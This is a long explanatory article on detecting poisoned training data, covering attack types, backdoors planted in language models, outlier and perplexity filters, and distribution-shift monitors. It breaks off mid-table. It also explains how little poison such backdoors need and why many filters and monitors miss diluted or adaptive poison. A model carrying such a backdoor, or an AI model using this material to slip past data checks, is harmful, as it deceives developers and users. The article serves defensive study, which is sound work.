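# Detecting poisoned training data with distribution-shift monitors, influence functions and embedding clusters

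## What poisoned training data is and what a detector must decide

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, developers collect emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" and run an algorithm that adjusts the filter's parameters (the numbers inside it) until its answers mostly match the labels. They build a large language model in a similar way, by training it on an enormous body of text to predict each next token (a word or part of one). In both cases, much of the data comes from people the developers don't know. In data poisoning, someone exploits this by adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does.

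A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker added or altered. Every other example counts as clean, even if it is strange or mislabelled, and large datasets contain many such examples. The poison fraction, ε, is the share of poisoned examples in a dataset, batch or class.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST lists only a few real-world cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed near-identical ransomware samples to the malware service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. All of these systems kept learning from new input after release, which gave attackers a way to poison them.

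Researchers have mostly looked for poisoned examples in three ways. They test for outliers and for distribution shift (a difference between the distributions that produced two datasets), trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, or look for suspicious groups among the vectors that a network computes for its inputs. How well these methods work depends first on what the attacker wanted.

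### What the attacker is after

The crudest poisoning attacks, which NIST calls availability attacks, aim to make a model worse at everything. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the poisoned emails were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words typical of legitimate mail, so the filter began throwing out legitimate mail too. Ordinary performance monitoring usually catches availability attacks because they reduce accuracy so much. An attacker who only flips labels may also need to flip a large percentage of those in the dataset.

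A targeted attack changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) gives the example of a speech recogniser that misclassifies a certain digit when a particular person says it. A general accuracy test is unlikely to include that person saying that digit.

In a backdoor attack, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the standard example, from 2017, an image classifier reads stop signs correctly until someone puts a small yellow sticker on one, and then it reports a speed limit sign. For a language model, the trigger might be a phrase. Backdoor attacks are harder to carry out than targeted attacks because someone must get the trigger into the deployed model's input as well as the training data, but they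 work on almost any input. The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted on inputs meant to cause it.

### Wrong labels, right labels and control of training

In the simplest backdoor attacks, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. For example, an attacker adds a small patch to the corner of a dog picture and labels it "aeroplane". Nothing else in the picture supports that label, so the model learns to rely on the patch. A person looking at the picture would spot the error. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot this way because every poisoned example has a label that looks correct.

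An attacker may not control how poisoned data is labeled. When someone submits a malicious file to a threat-intelligence platform, for example, antivirus engines assign the label. NIST calls the clean-label setting more realistic for this reason, and adds that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work. In 2020, however, Goldblum and colleagues complained that many published clean-label attacks allowed such large changes to the images that the corruption was visible. The distinction between clean-label and other poisoning attacks mostly doesn't apply to pretraining, a language model's first and largest stage of training, because raw text has no separate label to check.

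A bigger distinction is whether the attacker controls only some of the data or the training itself. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) classifies backdoor attacks this way. A data-only attacker adds poisoned examples to a dataset, and an unsuspecting developer trains on it with uncompromised code. An attacker who runs the training, or supplies the code or the finished model, can plant a backdoor by changing the parameters directly or adding a module to the network. The dataset may then contain no evidence of the attack. Methods that look for poisoned examples therefore assume a data-only attacker, or at least one who left evidence in the data.

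Attackers vary in how much they know, independently of how much they control. Some know nothing about the system, and others know the architecture, the rest of the data and the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it will face. It is the fairest test of a detector, though often the one on which the detector performs worst.

### From web page to deployed model

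In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of what an outsider posts in public comment sections would reach a language model's training set. Instead of posting on live sites, they replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then ran the altered pages through the processing steps that produced an open training corpus.

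About 3.4% of the pages had comments at all. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the step that strips a page down to plain text. Then came the filters: 28.8% of the remaining pages passed rules about length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of those passed a language check, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier. That leaves 5.5% of the pages that entered filtering. Multiplying through,

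0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of all pages. Small as that is, it is roughly twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to the same corpus.

For detection, it matters more that the filters treated planted and ordinary text similarly. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a gap that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Curation removes poison because it removes text of every kind, and it works as a detector only by accident. For example, some developers have a model rewrite their documents, and in the same study this step erased gibberish-type poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to shift a model's beliefs.

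The surviving text goes into pretraining. Before release, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of instructions and example answers, which can change the effect of the poison. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text slanted towards one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the slant, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

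A defender can step in at several points on this route, with different things in hand at each.

Before training, the defender has only the data, and can compare examples with one another or with trusted data, a set of examples the defender believes to be clean. Removing a document at this stage takes almost no effort, and no model has learned from it yet. But the defender has to look for unusual examples without knowing what the attacker was trying to do, and clean examples are often unusual too.

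Once a model has trained on the data, the defender also has its embeddings, the vectors that the network computes for an input at a chosen layer. A model that has learned to connect a trigger with an answer has probably encoded the trigger somewhere in those vectors, and several detectors assume that the poisoned examples form a separate group there (latent separability). The model used for inspection need not be the one that is deployed. Pal and colleagues describe a user who receives a dataset from a third party and may train any model on it just to examine the data. This extra training run takes little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a large language model, which would have to be trained once to find the poison and again without it.

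The last opportunity to detect poisoning comes after someone has seen a bad output. The defender can then work backwards from that input and output (the query) to the training examples with the most influence on it. An example's influence is the change in the model's behaviour that would follow from removing or reweighting it. NIST lists this approach under "poison forensics" and treats it as an added layer for when other defences have failed. The defender has more information than at any earlier stage, but the model has already misbehaved, and a backdoor produces no bad output to trace until someone types its trigger.

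Trusted data matters at all of these points. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also sorts poisoning defences by stage, and describes those applied after training as relying on access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. Someone has to assemble that dataset and correctly judge that it is clean.

### Scores, thresholds and a table of counts

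Nearly every detector, whatever its theory, assigns each example or batch a score and flags those on the wrong side of a threshold.

One image method shows how this goes. Scaled prediction consistency, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values by 2, by 3 and so on up to 12, and counts how often the model's predicted class stays the same:

score = (number of scales with an unchanged prediction) ÷ 11.

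The method assumes that a trigger controls the prediction so strongly that brightening the image doesn't change it, whereas an ordinary image soon becomes unrecognisable to the model. Poisoned images should therefore score near 1. Pal and colleagues found that some poisoned images scored low because the trigger washed out at high brightness, and some clean images scored high because the main object was dark enough to keep its shape. For one of the attacks they tried, the score distributions of poisoned and clean images were indistinguishable. Where scores overlap, no threshold separates the two groups, so the defender has to trade off missing poisoned images against discarding clean ones.

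Setting the threshold also requires information. Pal and colleagues tabulated nine earlier methods for identifying backdoor examples. Four needed extra clean data, and six needed a person to set the threshold, either by rule of thumb or by knowing the poison fraction in advance. Every method needed at least one of these. The comparison favors the tenth method they were introducing, which needed neither, but the requirements are easy to check.

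To illustrate the measures, suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned (ε = 1%), and a detector flags 278.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Although the detector flags only 2% of clean examples, about seven in ten of the examples it flags are clean, because clean examples are so much more common than poisoned ones. Papers often also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly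 chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less so for running one.

These figures don't measure whether the defence worked. To find that out, the defender deletes the 278 flagged examples, trains the model again, and measures the attack success rate. Suppose 190 of 200 test inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's answer before the clean-up (95%), and 30 do so afterwards (15%). The detector was then useful even though it missed a fifth of the poison. But whether 80% recall is enough depends on how many poisoned examples the attack needs. If 20 can teach the behaviour, the attack success rate could still be 95% after the clean-up.

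### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data needed to attack a language model as a percentage of its training data. A 2024 experiment, for example, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if the required percentage were fixed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each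 dataset and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its success by adding the trigger to a prompt and recording the rise in the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this made no visible difference to the results.

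They found the same pattern with a subtler behaviour, a switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poison fractions between 0.1% and 5%. The number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted the attack success rate, regardless of the fraction. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each a little less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer learning steps on poisoned data.

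Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a language-switching version on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. But on the 1,000-example set, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate (the size of each training step) fell. The 20 poisoned examples that remain in the table of counts could therefore be enough for an attack in one training run but not in another.

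These findings have limits. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes it as covering "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", which fits the pretraining experiments better than the fine-tuning ones. No model pretrained in the study exceeded 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor survives realistic later training. When they fine-tuned the German-switching 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. Other researchers have found more persistent backdoors, so whether backdoors survive later training seems to be an open question. It matters less to someone screening data before training, since the poison is in the dataset whether or not its effect lasts.

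The consequence for the poison fraction is simple division. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them hold 420,000 tokens, and in a dataset of T tokens

ε = 420,000 ÷ T.

The same amount of poisoned text makes up 0.0035% of 12 billion tokens, the standard amount for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% of 260 billion. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, the largest dataset would have required around 155,000 documents of that length.

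Overall damage to a model, unlike a backdoor's success, depends on the fraction of training data that is poisoned, which is one reason a backdoor can go unnoticed. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens at random, with no trigger, and measured the rise Δ in perplexity on clean text relative to a matched clean model. The rise roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a. A textbook argument gives a = 2, because a small ε moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss on clean text, which is flat at its minimum, grows with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry an outsized share of the signal. They prove it for a simplified regression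 model and leave its extension to language models as a hypothesis. Under either explanation, the damage fades as ε goes to zero. If the law holds at fractions as small as those in the backdoor experiments, a fixed batch of 250 documents harms general quality less and less as datasets grow, while the backdoor works as well as before, so monitoring the model's average performance won't reveal it.

NIST observes that cleaning training data works best when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it, but the recall a defender needs rises with the number of poisoned documents, which only the attacker knows. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for the attack to work, as in the gibberish experiments, a defender facing 250 must catch at least 150 of them, a recall of 60%. The required recall rises to 80% for 500 poisoned documents and 90% for 1,000. At any fixed false-positive rate, false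 alarms also increase with the number of clean documents.

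## Outlier tests on individual training examples

A defender can give every example an outlier score, which measures how much it differs from the rest of the data, and discard the examples that score highest. This doesn't require training a model on the suspect data. But an example can differ from the rest in several ways, and a test finds only the poison that is unusual in the way it measures.

### Five ways to measure oddness

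Most outlier tests need each example as a list of numbers, called features. These can be pixel brightness values for an image or word counts for an email. An example with d features is a point x in d-dimensional space, usually with a label y.

One of the simplest scores is the distance from the middle of the class. The defender averages all the points labelled y to get a class centre μ_y, and computes

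score = ‖x − μ_y‖,

where ‖·‖ means ordinary straight-line distance. An example counts as normal if it resembles the average member of its class. This works for a class that forms one compact cloud. If the spam in a dataset consists of pharmacy adverts and fake invoices, though, the average spam email resembles neither, and a perfectly typical fake invoice can get a high score.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid that problem. The defender chooses a reference set D and measures the distance from x to the k-th closest point in it:

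score = d_k(x, D).

This kind of test treats an example as normal if at least k others resemble it, no matter how many separate clusters the class forms. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) compared several such scores, using k = 5, in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They also tried the local outlier factor, which divides the average density around an example's neighbours by the density around the example itself, so that an example in a naturally sparse region doesn't score high just because the region is sparse.

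For flipped labels there is a more direct test, which Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe among earlier defences. In its simplest form, the defender finds the k nearest neighbours of an example, whatever their labels, and computes

score = (neighbours whose label differs from y) ÷ k.

An example is normal if similar examples share its label. Clean-label poison tends to pass, since its label is the one its neighbours have.

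An isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector from 2008, doesn't use distances at all. The algorithm takes a small random sample of the data, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting the parts until the points are alone, and then builds many more such trees from other samples. Odd points tend to end up alone after a few splits, while points in a crowd take many. If h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the number expected for a sample of n points, then

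score = 2^(−h(x)/c(n)).

For the usual sample of 256 points, c is about 10.2. An example that takes 5 splits to isolate scores about 0.71, and one that takes the expected number scores 0.5. An example is "normal" in this test if it is hard to separate from the other points.

The remaining scores come from a reference model, one that somebody trained earlier on other data. For a labelled example, the score is the loss, −ln p(y | x), which is high when the model gives the label a low probability. For a text of n tokens t₁ … t_n, it is the perplexity:

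perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(t_i | t₁ … t_{i−1}) ).

A perplexity test treats a text as normal if a reference model predicts it well, which means its perplexity is low. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity is 20. A variant in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text in two and compares the perplexity of the parts, because poisoned texts often read less smoothly in some places than in others. That paper concerns documents that a language model looks up rather than trains on.

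A defender can compute the first four scores without trusted data by using the suspect dataset as its own reference, assuming the poison is too scarce to change what is typical. If trusted data is available, the defender can compute the centres, neighbours and thresholds from that instead. A reference model needs no trusted examples during screening, but the defender has to trust the data it was trained on.

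Razmi and Xiong tested the class-centre score on four pairs of image classes, with 10% poison in the training data. Classifiers were usually less accurate when the detector computed its centres from the contaminated data rather than from clean data. The detector also discarded many clean images. It still improved the accuracy of a simple classifier, because leaving poison in would have harmed that classifier more than losing clean images did.

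### Training with and without a candidate

Reject on Negative Impact measures harm directly instead of oddness. It comes from the same researchers as the 2008 attack on spam filters. The defender trains a spam filter on a base set T, trains another on T plus one candidate email z, and tests both on held-out emails:

harm(z) = accuracy after training on T − accuracy after training on T and z.

If the accuracy falls by more than a chosen amount, the defender rejects the email. The method treats an example as normal if it doesn't harm accuracy, so the defender doesn't need to know what poison looks like. But the held-out emails must be trustworthy, because the defender judges every candidate by them.

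Testing examples individually is slow because each candidate needs its own training run, and if T grows along with the dataset, each run also takes longer. If training takes one minute, testing 10,000 candidates takes about a week. With ten times the data, there are ten times as many runs, each about ten times as long, and testing takes nearly two years. Training on a smaller base set helps, but Paudice and colleagues say that even this can be impractical, and that the method can overfit when there are few examples relative to the number of features. Later researchers reduced the computation by testing whole groups of examples at once, or by using influence functions to estimate each example's effect without retraining.

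Even with unlimited computing power, the method would detect backdoors poorly, because they barely change accuracy unless the held-out emails include the trigger. One poisoned document out of 250 may also have no measurable effect by itself.

### Poison made only to do damage

Paudice and colleagues examined whether outlier tests that need little computation could stop the strongest attacks then known on linear classifiers, which decide between two classes by adding up weighted features. In these attacks, an algorithm chooses the poisoned examples to raise the classifier's error as much as possible. The attacker knows the training data and the learning method, but the algorithm does not account for any filter.

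Such poison tends to lie far from the clean data. A linear classifier's output is w·x + b, where w holds its weights, and the loss on a poisoned example can grow without limit as |w·x| grows. An attacker who cares only about damage therefore moves x as far out as the constraints allow. In a toy problem with two features, Paudice and colleagues drew 25 clean points for each class and added one poisoned point. The validation error rose as the poisoned point moved away from the clean data, and the point ended up at the edge of the permitted range. It changed the decision boundary considerably, but it was also quite different from the clean points in its class.

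The main test used Spambase, a collection of emails reduced to 54 yes-or-no word features, and 784-pixel images of handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. Each classifier trained on 200 emails or 800 digits, and the defender had an equal amount of trusted data. The defender split the trusted data by class, computed outlier scores within each class, and set the threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, the filter should discard about 1% of clean examples. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to at most 20% of the clean ones, or 40 emails to a set of 200.

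The table gives the classifiers' error on clean test data, averaged over ten random splits, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. The one-class support vector machine detector draws a boundary around most of the trusted data.

| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Distance to 5th neighbour | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
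| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | 11.4% | 13.7% | 3.9% | 7.8% |

Paudice and colleagues don't report recall, but on Spambase the error with the nearest-neighbour filter was the same at every poison level they tried, which suggests that the filter removed all the poison. On MNIST, the filters prevented most but not all of the damage.

The outlier tests did less well against label flipping. When the attacker flipped the labels of randomly chosen emails, at the 20% level, the error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. A relabelled email keeps the features of a real email, so on average it lies closer to the clean examples of its new class than an optimised poison example does. Without a filter, flipping did less damage than the optimised attack, but filtering prevented a smaller share of that damage.

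Razmi and Xiong scored features and labels together. Their detector combines an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, with a classifier that predicts the label. The score is a weighted sum of the rebuilding error, which catches distorted images, and the classifier's loss, which catches flipped labels. They trained the detector on data that was about 10% poisoned, and stopped the classifier's training early so that it would learn the common patterns but not the poison. On one pair of MNIST digits, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was close to 1 for flipped labels, optimised poison and a mixture of attacks. They did not test backdoors.

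### Backdoor poison in a set of faces

Someone planting a backdoor isn't trying to cause general damage, so they have no reason to make the poisoned examples extreme. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition models trained on about 600,000 images. With a trigger such as a pair of glasses, around 50 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

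The first test, counting the images under each label, did not reveal the poison. All the poisoned images were labeled with the same target person's name, but the clean dataset already had far more images of some people than of others, so an extra 50 under one name didn't stand out. Label counts might work on a deliberately balanced dataset, or where the defender knew the right count for each class in advance.

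One outlier test averaged the entire training set and removed the 5% of images farthest from that average, or about 30,000 of 600,000 images. The filter removed no poisoned images in either of the two attacks tested.

This was a weaker test than the one in the Spambase and MNIST experiments. Chen and colleagues measured distance from the average of all faces rather than the average face of the person named in the label, and they had no trusted examples of each class. A face with the wrong name might have stood out more when compared with other photographs of that person. The result still shows that images can create a backdoor in a model without being unusual for the dataset as a whole.

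### When the attacker plans for the filter

Paudice and colleagues optimised their attacks without accounting for the filter, so their results are little evidence of how filtering performs against an adaptive attacker. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied poison optimised with the filtering rule in mind. The filters included nearest-neighbour distance, training loss, and a score that uses singular-value decomposition to measure how far an example departs from the main directions in which the data vary.

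With 3% poison, the error of a spam classifier on the Enron email dataset rose from 3% to 24%, and the error of a classifier on IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. On Spambase, 20% poison with no filter raised the error by only about 8 percentage points, although the datasets differ too much for an exact comparison.

The filters relied on the false assumption that a poisoned example must look unusual on its own to do damage. Their baseline for normal also came from data that included both clean and poisoned examples, so the poison influenced the standard used to detect it. The experiments are old and used simple classifiers, but the assumption isn't specific to simple classifiers.

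A filter that misses some poison can still limit the damage, because any poisoned example that survives must lie in the region the filter accepts. One can then search that region for the most harmful set of examples. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) used this reasoning to compute approximate upper bounds on the loss of a model whose developer removes outliers before training. Paudice and colleagues objected that the bound applies to a mathematical stand-in for the error rate and may be quite loose.

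### Why raw pixels and word counts mislead

Distances between raw images mostly measure differences that are irrelevant to what the image shows. In an MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1, turning a 3 × 3 patch from black to white moves the image by √9 = 3 units, while brightening every pixel by 0.2 moves it by √(784 × 0.04) = 5.6. A person would see the brightened image as the same digit in better light, but it is almost twice as far from the original as the patched one. A trigger like this patch can change the pixels only slightly and still be easy for a network to learn.

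Having many features makes this worse. If the features are independent, the typical squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of features, d, but its spread grows only with √d. The distances therefore become more alike relative to their size, and a large distance is a weaker sign of an outlier. Real pixels are correlated, so the effect is weaker than this calculation suggests, but density is still hard to estimate with 784 features and a few hundred examples per class. Paudice and colleagues give this as the likely reason the local outlier factor did best on Spambase and worst on MNIST. At a stricter threshold, the 90th percentile, its MNIST error with 20% poison was 15.5%.

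Word counts have similar problems. Two reviews can express the same opinion in almost entirely different words, and adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but changes only one count. A three-word trigger barely affects the counts for a thousand-word document, whose distance from other documents depends mostly on its length and subject. Defenders can compute the same distances on learned embeddings, which capture more of the meaning, but then they also have to trust how the embedding model was trained.

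### Perplexity filters on language-model data

Perplexity avoids the distance problem because a language model accounts for word order and context. Perplexity works best on text that reads badly, so the gibberish documents used to poison models of up to 13 billion parameters would probably have been easy to find this way.

In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned pretraining text as low quality, but this was a favourable case because the poison's creators had not tried to disguise it. The paper also proposes a perplexity filter, on weaker evidence. It gives the poisoned texts' average perplexity under a Llama model (8.6) but no figure for clean text, so readers can't work out a false-positive rate.

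Perplexity has done badly at separating fluent poison from clean data where researchers have compared the two. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) covers poison that makes a model reproduce copyrighted text. In its experiments, which used the open model Pythia-6.9b to compute perplexity, a threshold strict enough to remove most of the poison would also remove most of the clean data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8 and benign ones 14.1, so a filter for high perplexity would tend to discard the benign responses.

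*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested the filter on written-out reasoning, using 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, would remove 15 poisoned examples and 1,782 clean ones. About 0.8% of the removed examples would be poisoned, compared with an expected 1% if the defender deleted examples at random.

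More elaborate text detectors haven't solved the problem either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors built for text, plus a language model that scored each example's quality. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.378 but missed most of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary, on-topic question-and-answer pairs.

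The most detailed figures come from Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score poisoned and clean inputs from three datasets: exam questions (MMLU), tweets (TweetEval) and harmless requests that models tend to refuse (FalseReject). They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of clean inputs as poisoned.

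| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.7 | 20.7 | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| TweetEval | 233.1 | 59.0 | 9.8% | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.4 | 34.8 | 8.4% | 0% |

An AUROC well below 50% means that the poison differs from the clean data in the opposite direction from the one the filter is designed to catch. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for low scores might work better. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of about 90% on the tweets and 92% on the harmless requests, though only 59% on the exam questions. But a defender would have to choose the direction before knowing what the poison looked like. Some of the gap on the tweets and harmless requests may come from subject matter, because the trigger in both datasets was a topic. Reversing the filter also wouldn't help where the two distributions overlap heavily,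 as they did in *Thought-Transfer*. A gap this large in the median might still show up in a comparison of whole batches, even if no single text looked suspicious.

Wu and colleagues also scored the outputs by their loss under a model they had already fine-tuned on the poisoned data for two epochs (passes through the dataset). Filtering out high losses failed again, with an AUROC of 2.9% on the exam questions and 0% on the other two datasets. The model had learned the poisoned answers so well that they almost always had a lower loss than the clean answers. A defender who knew to look for unusually low losses could have separated the two almost perfectly.

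## Distribution-shift monitors on batches and data streams

Poisoned examples that look ordinary individually can still change the make-up of a batch if enough similar ones arrive together, as a large group of the low-perplexity tweets would. Distribution-shift monitors check for such changes by comparing a new batch with a reference batch, ideally of trusted data.

The comparison usually produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same distribution. The defender raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level α, often 5%. At that level, about one comparison in twenty causes a false alarm when the distribution hasn't changed. An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which examples are poisoned, or whether any are.

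### Comparing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single number per example, such as its perplexity or length. For every possible value z, the defender works out the share of reference examples at or below z, F_ref(z), and the same share for the new batch, F_new(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_new(z) − F_ref(z)|.

Suppose 40% of the reference texts and 48% of the new ones have a perplexity of 100 or less. If the gap is no larger at any other perplexity, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.08. With n examples in each batch, the threshold for α = 5% is about 1.36 × √(2/n). For batches of 1,000 that is 0.061, and D exceeds it, which raises an alarm. A shift of the same size toward higher perplexity would also raise one, so the defender doesn't need to guess the direction in advance.

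If a fraction ε of the new batch is poisoned and the rest matches the reference, the true gap measured by this statistic is at most ε, however strange the poisoned examples are. With 100,000 examples in each batch, the threshold is 0.0061. Poison at ε = 0.1% adds at most 0.001 to the statistic, so it will usually go undetected.

Most examples have many features, and testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing α by the number of tests, so with 32 features a p-value has to fall below 0.05 ÷ 32, or about 0.0016. Testing features separately also misses changes in how features vary together, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. For example, if half the film reviews in a batch are favourable with five stars and half are unfavourable with one star, swapping the star ratings leaves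 the mix of wording and the mix of stars unchanged, so neither feature's test detects the swap.

### Comparing whole examples

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and defenders often set it to the median distance between examples in the two batches. For reference examples x and new examples y,

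MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y),

where the first two averages leave out the similarity of an example to itself. If both batches came from the same distribution, examples are on average as similar to those in the other batch as to those in their own, and the result is close to zero. If the new batch contains a cluster unlike anything in the reference, its members resemble one another more than they resemble the reference examples, and the result rises.

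The threshold comes from a permutation test. The defender pools the two batches, randomly splits the examples into two new batches of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD². Any difference between the new batches is due to chance. After 1,000 such splits, the defender raises an alarm at the 5% level if the original MMD² is higher than about 950 of the recomputed values.

Dilution affects MMD even more visibly than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If a fraction ε of the new batch is poisoned, the true MMD² is ε² times its value for a fully poisoned batch, or one ten-thousandth of that value at ε = 1%. The computation also grows with the square of the batch size, and two batches of 100,000 examples contain about 20 billion pairs.

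The choice of kernel also affects what maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect. Most of the evidence concerns inputs altered to fool a trained model, rather than poisoned training data. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), MMD with a Gaussian kernel needed only 50 altered inputs to detect the difference for most datasets and models, but the suspect sample consisted entirely of altered inputs. Other researchers had found that MMD missed such inputs. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attributed this partly to the Gaussian kernel's limited ability to represent the differences. They detected the altered inputs after switching to a kernel built on a neural network, tuning it for sensitivity and correcting for dependence between the inputs.

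### Training a classifier to tell the batches apart

A defender can also label every reference example 0 and every new example 1, then train a classifier on half of each batch to predict which batch an example came from. The defender tests the classifier on the other halves. If the two batches came from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy should be about 50%. A binomial test then gives the probability of reaching the measured accuracy by guessing.

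Suppose poison is the only difference between the batches and the classifier detects it perfectly. The classifier still can't tell which batch a clean example came from, so its expected accuracy can't exceed 50% + ε/2. At ε = 1% the limit is 50.5%. With 100,000 held-out examples, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so a result of 50.5% would be about three standard errors above chance. At ε = 0.1% the limit is 50.05%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

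In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared all three kinds of test on MNIST digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered part of the test set with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes, and counted how often each test detected a shift at α = 5%. The most successful method passed every image through an ordinary image classifier and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's output probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often this method detected a shift, averaged over the kinds of change.

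| Share of images altered | 100 test images | 1,000 test images | 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
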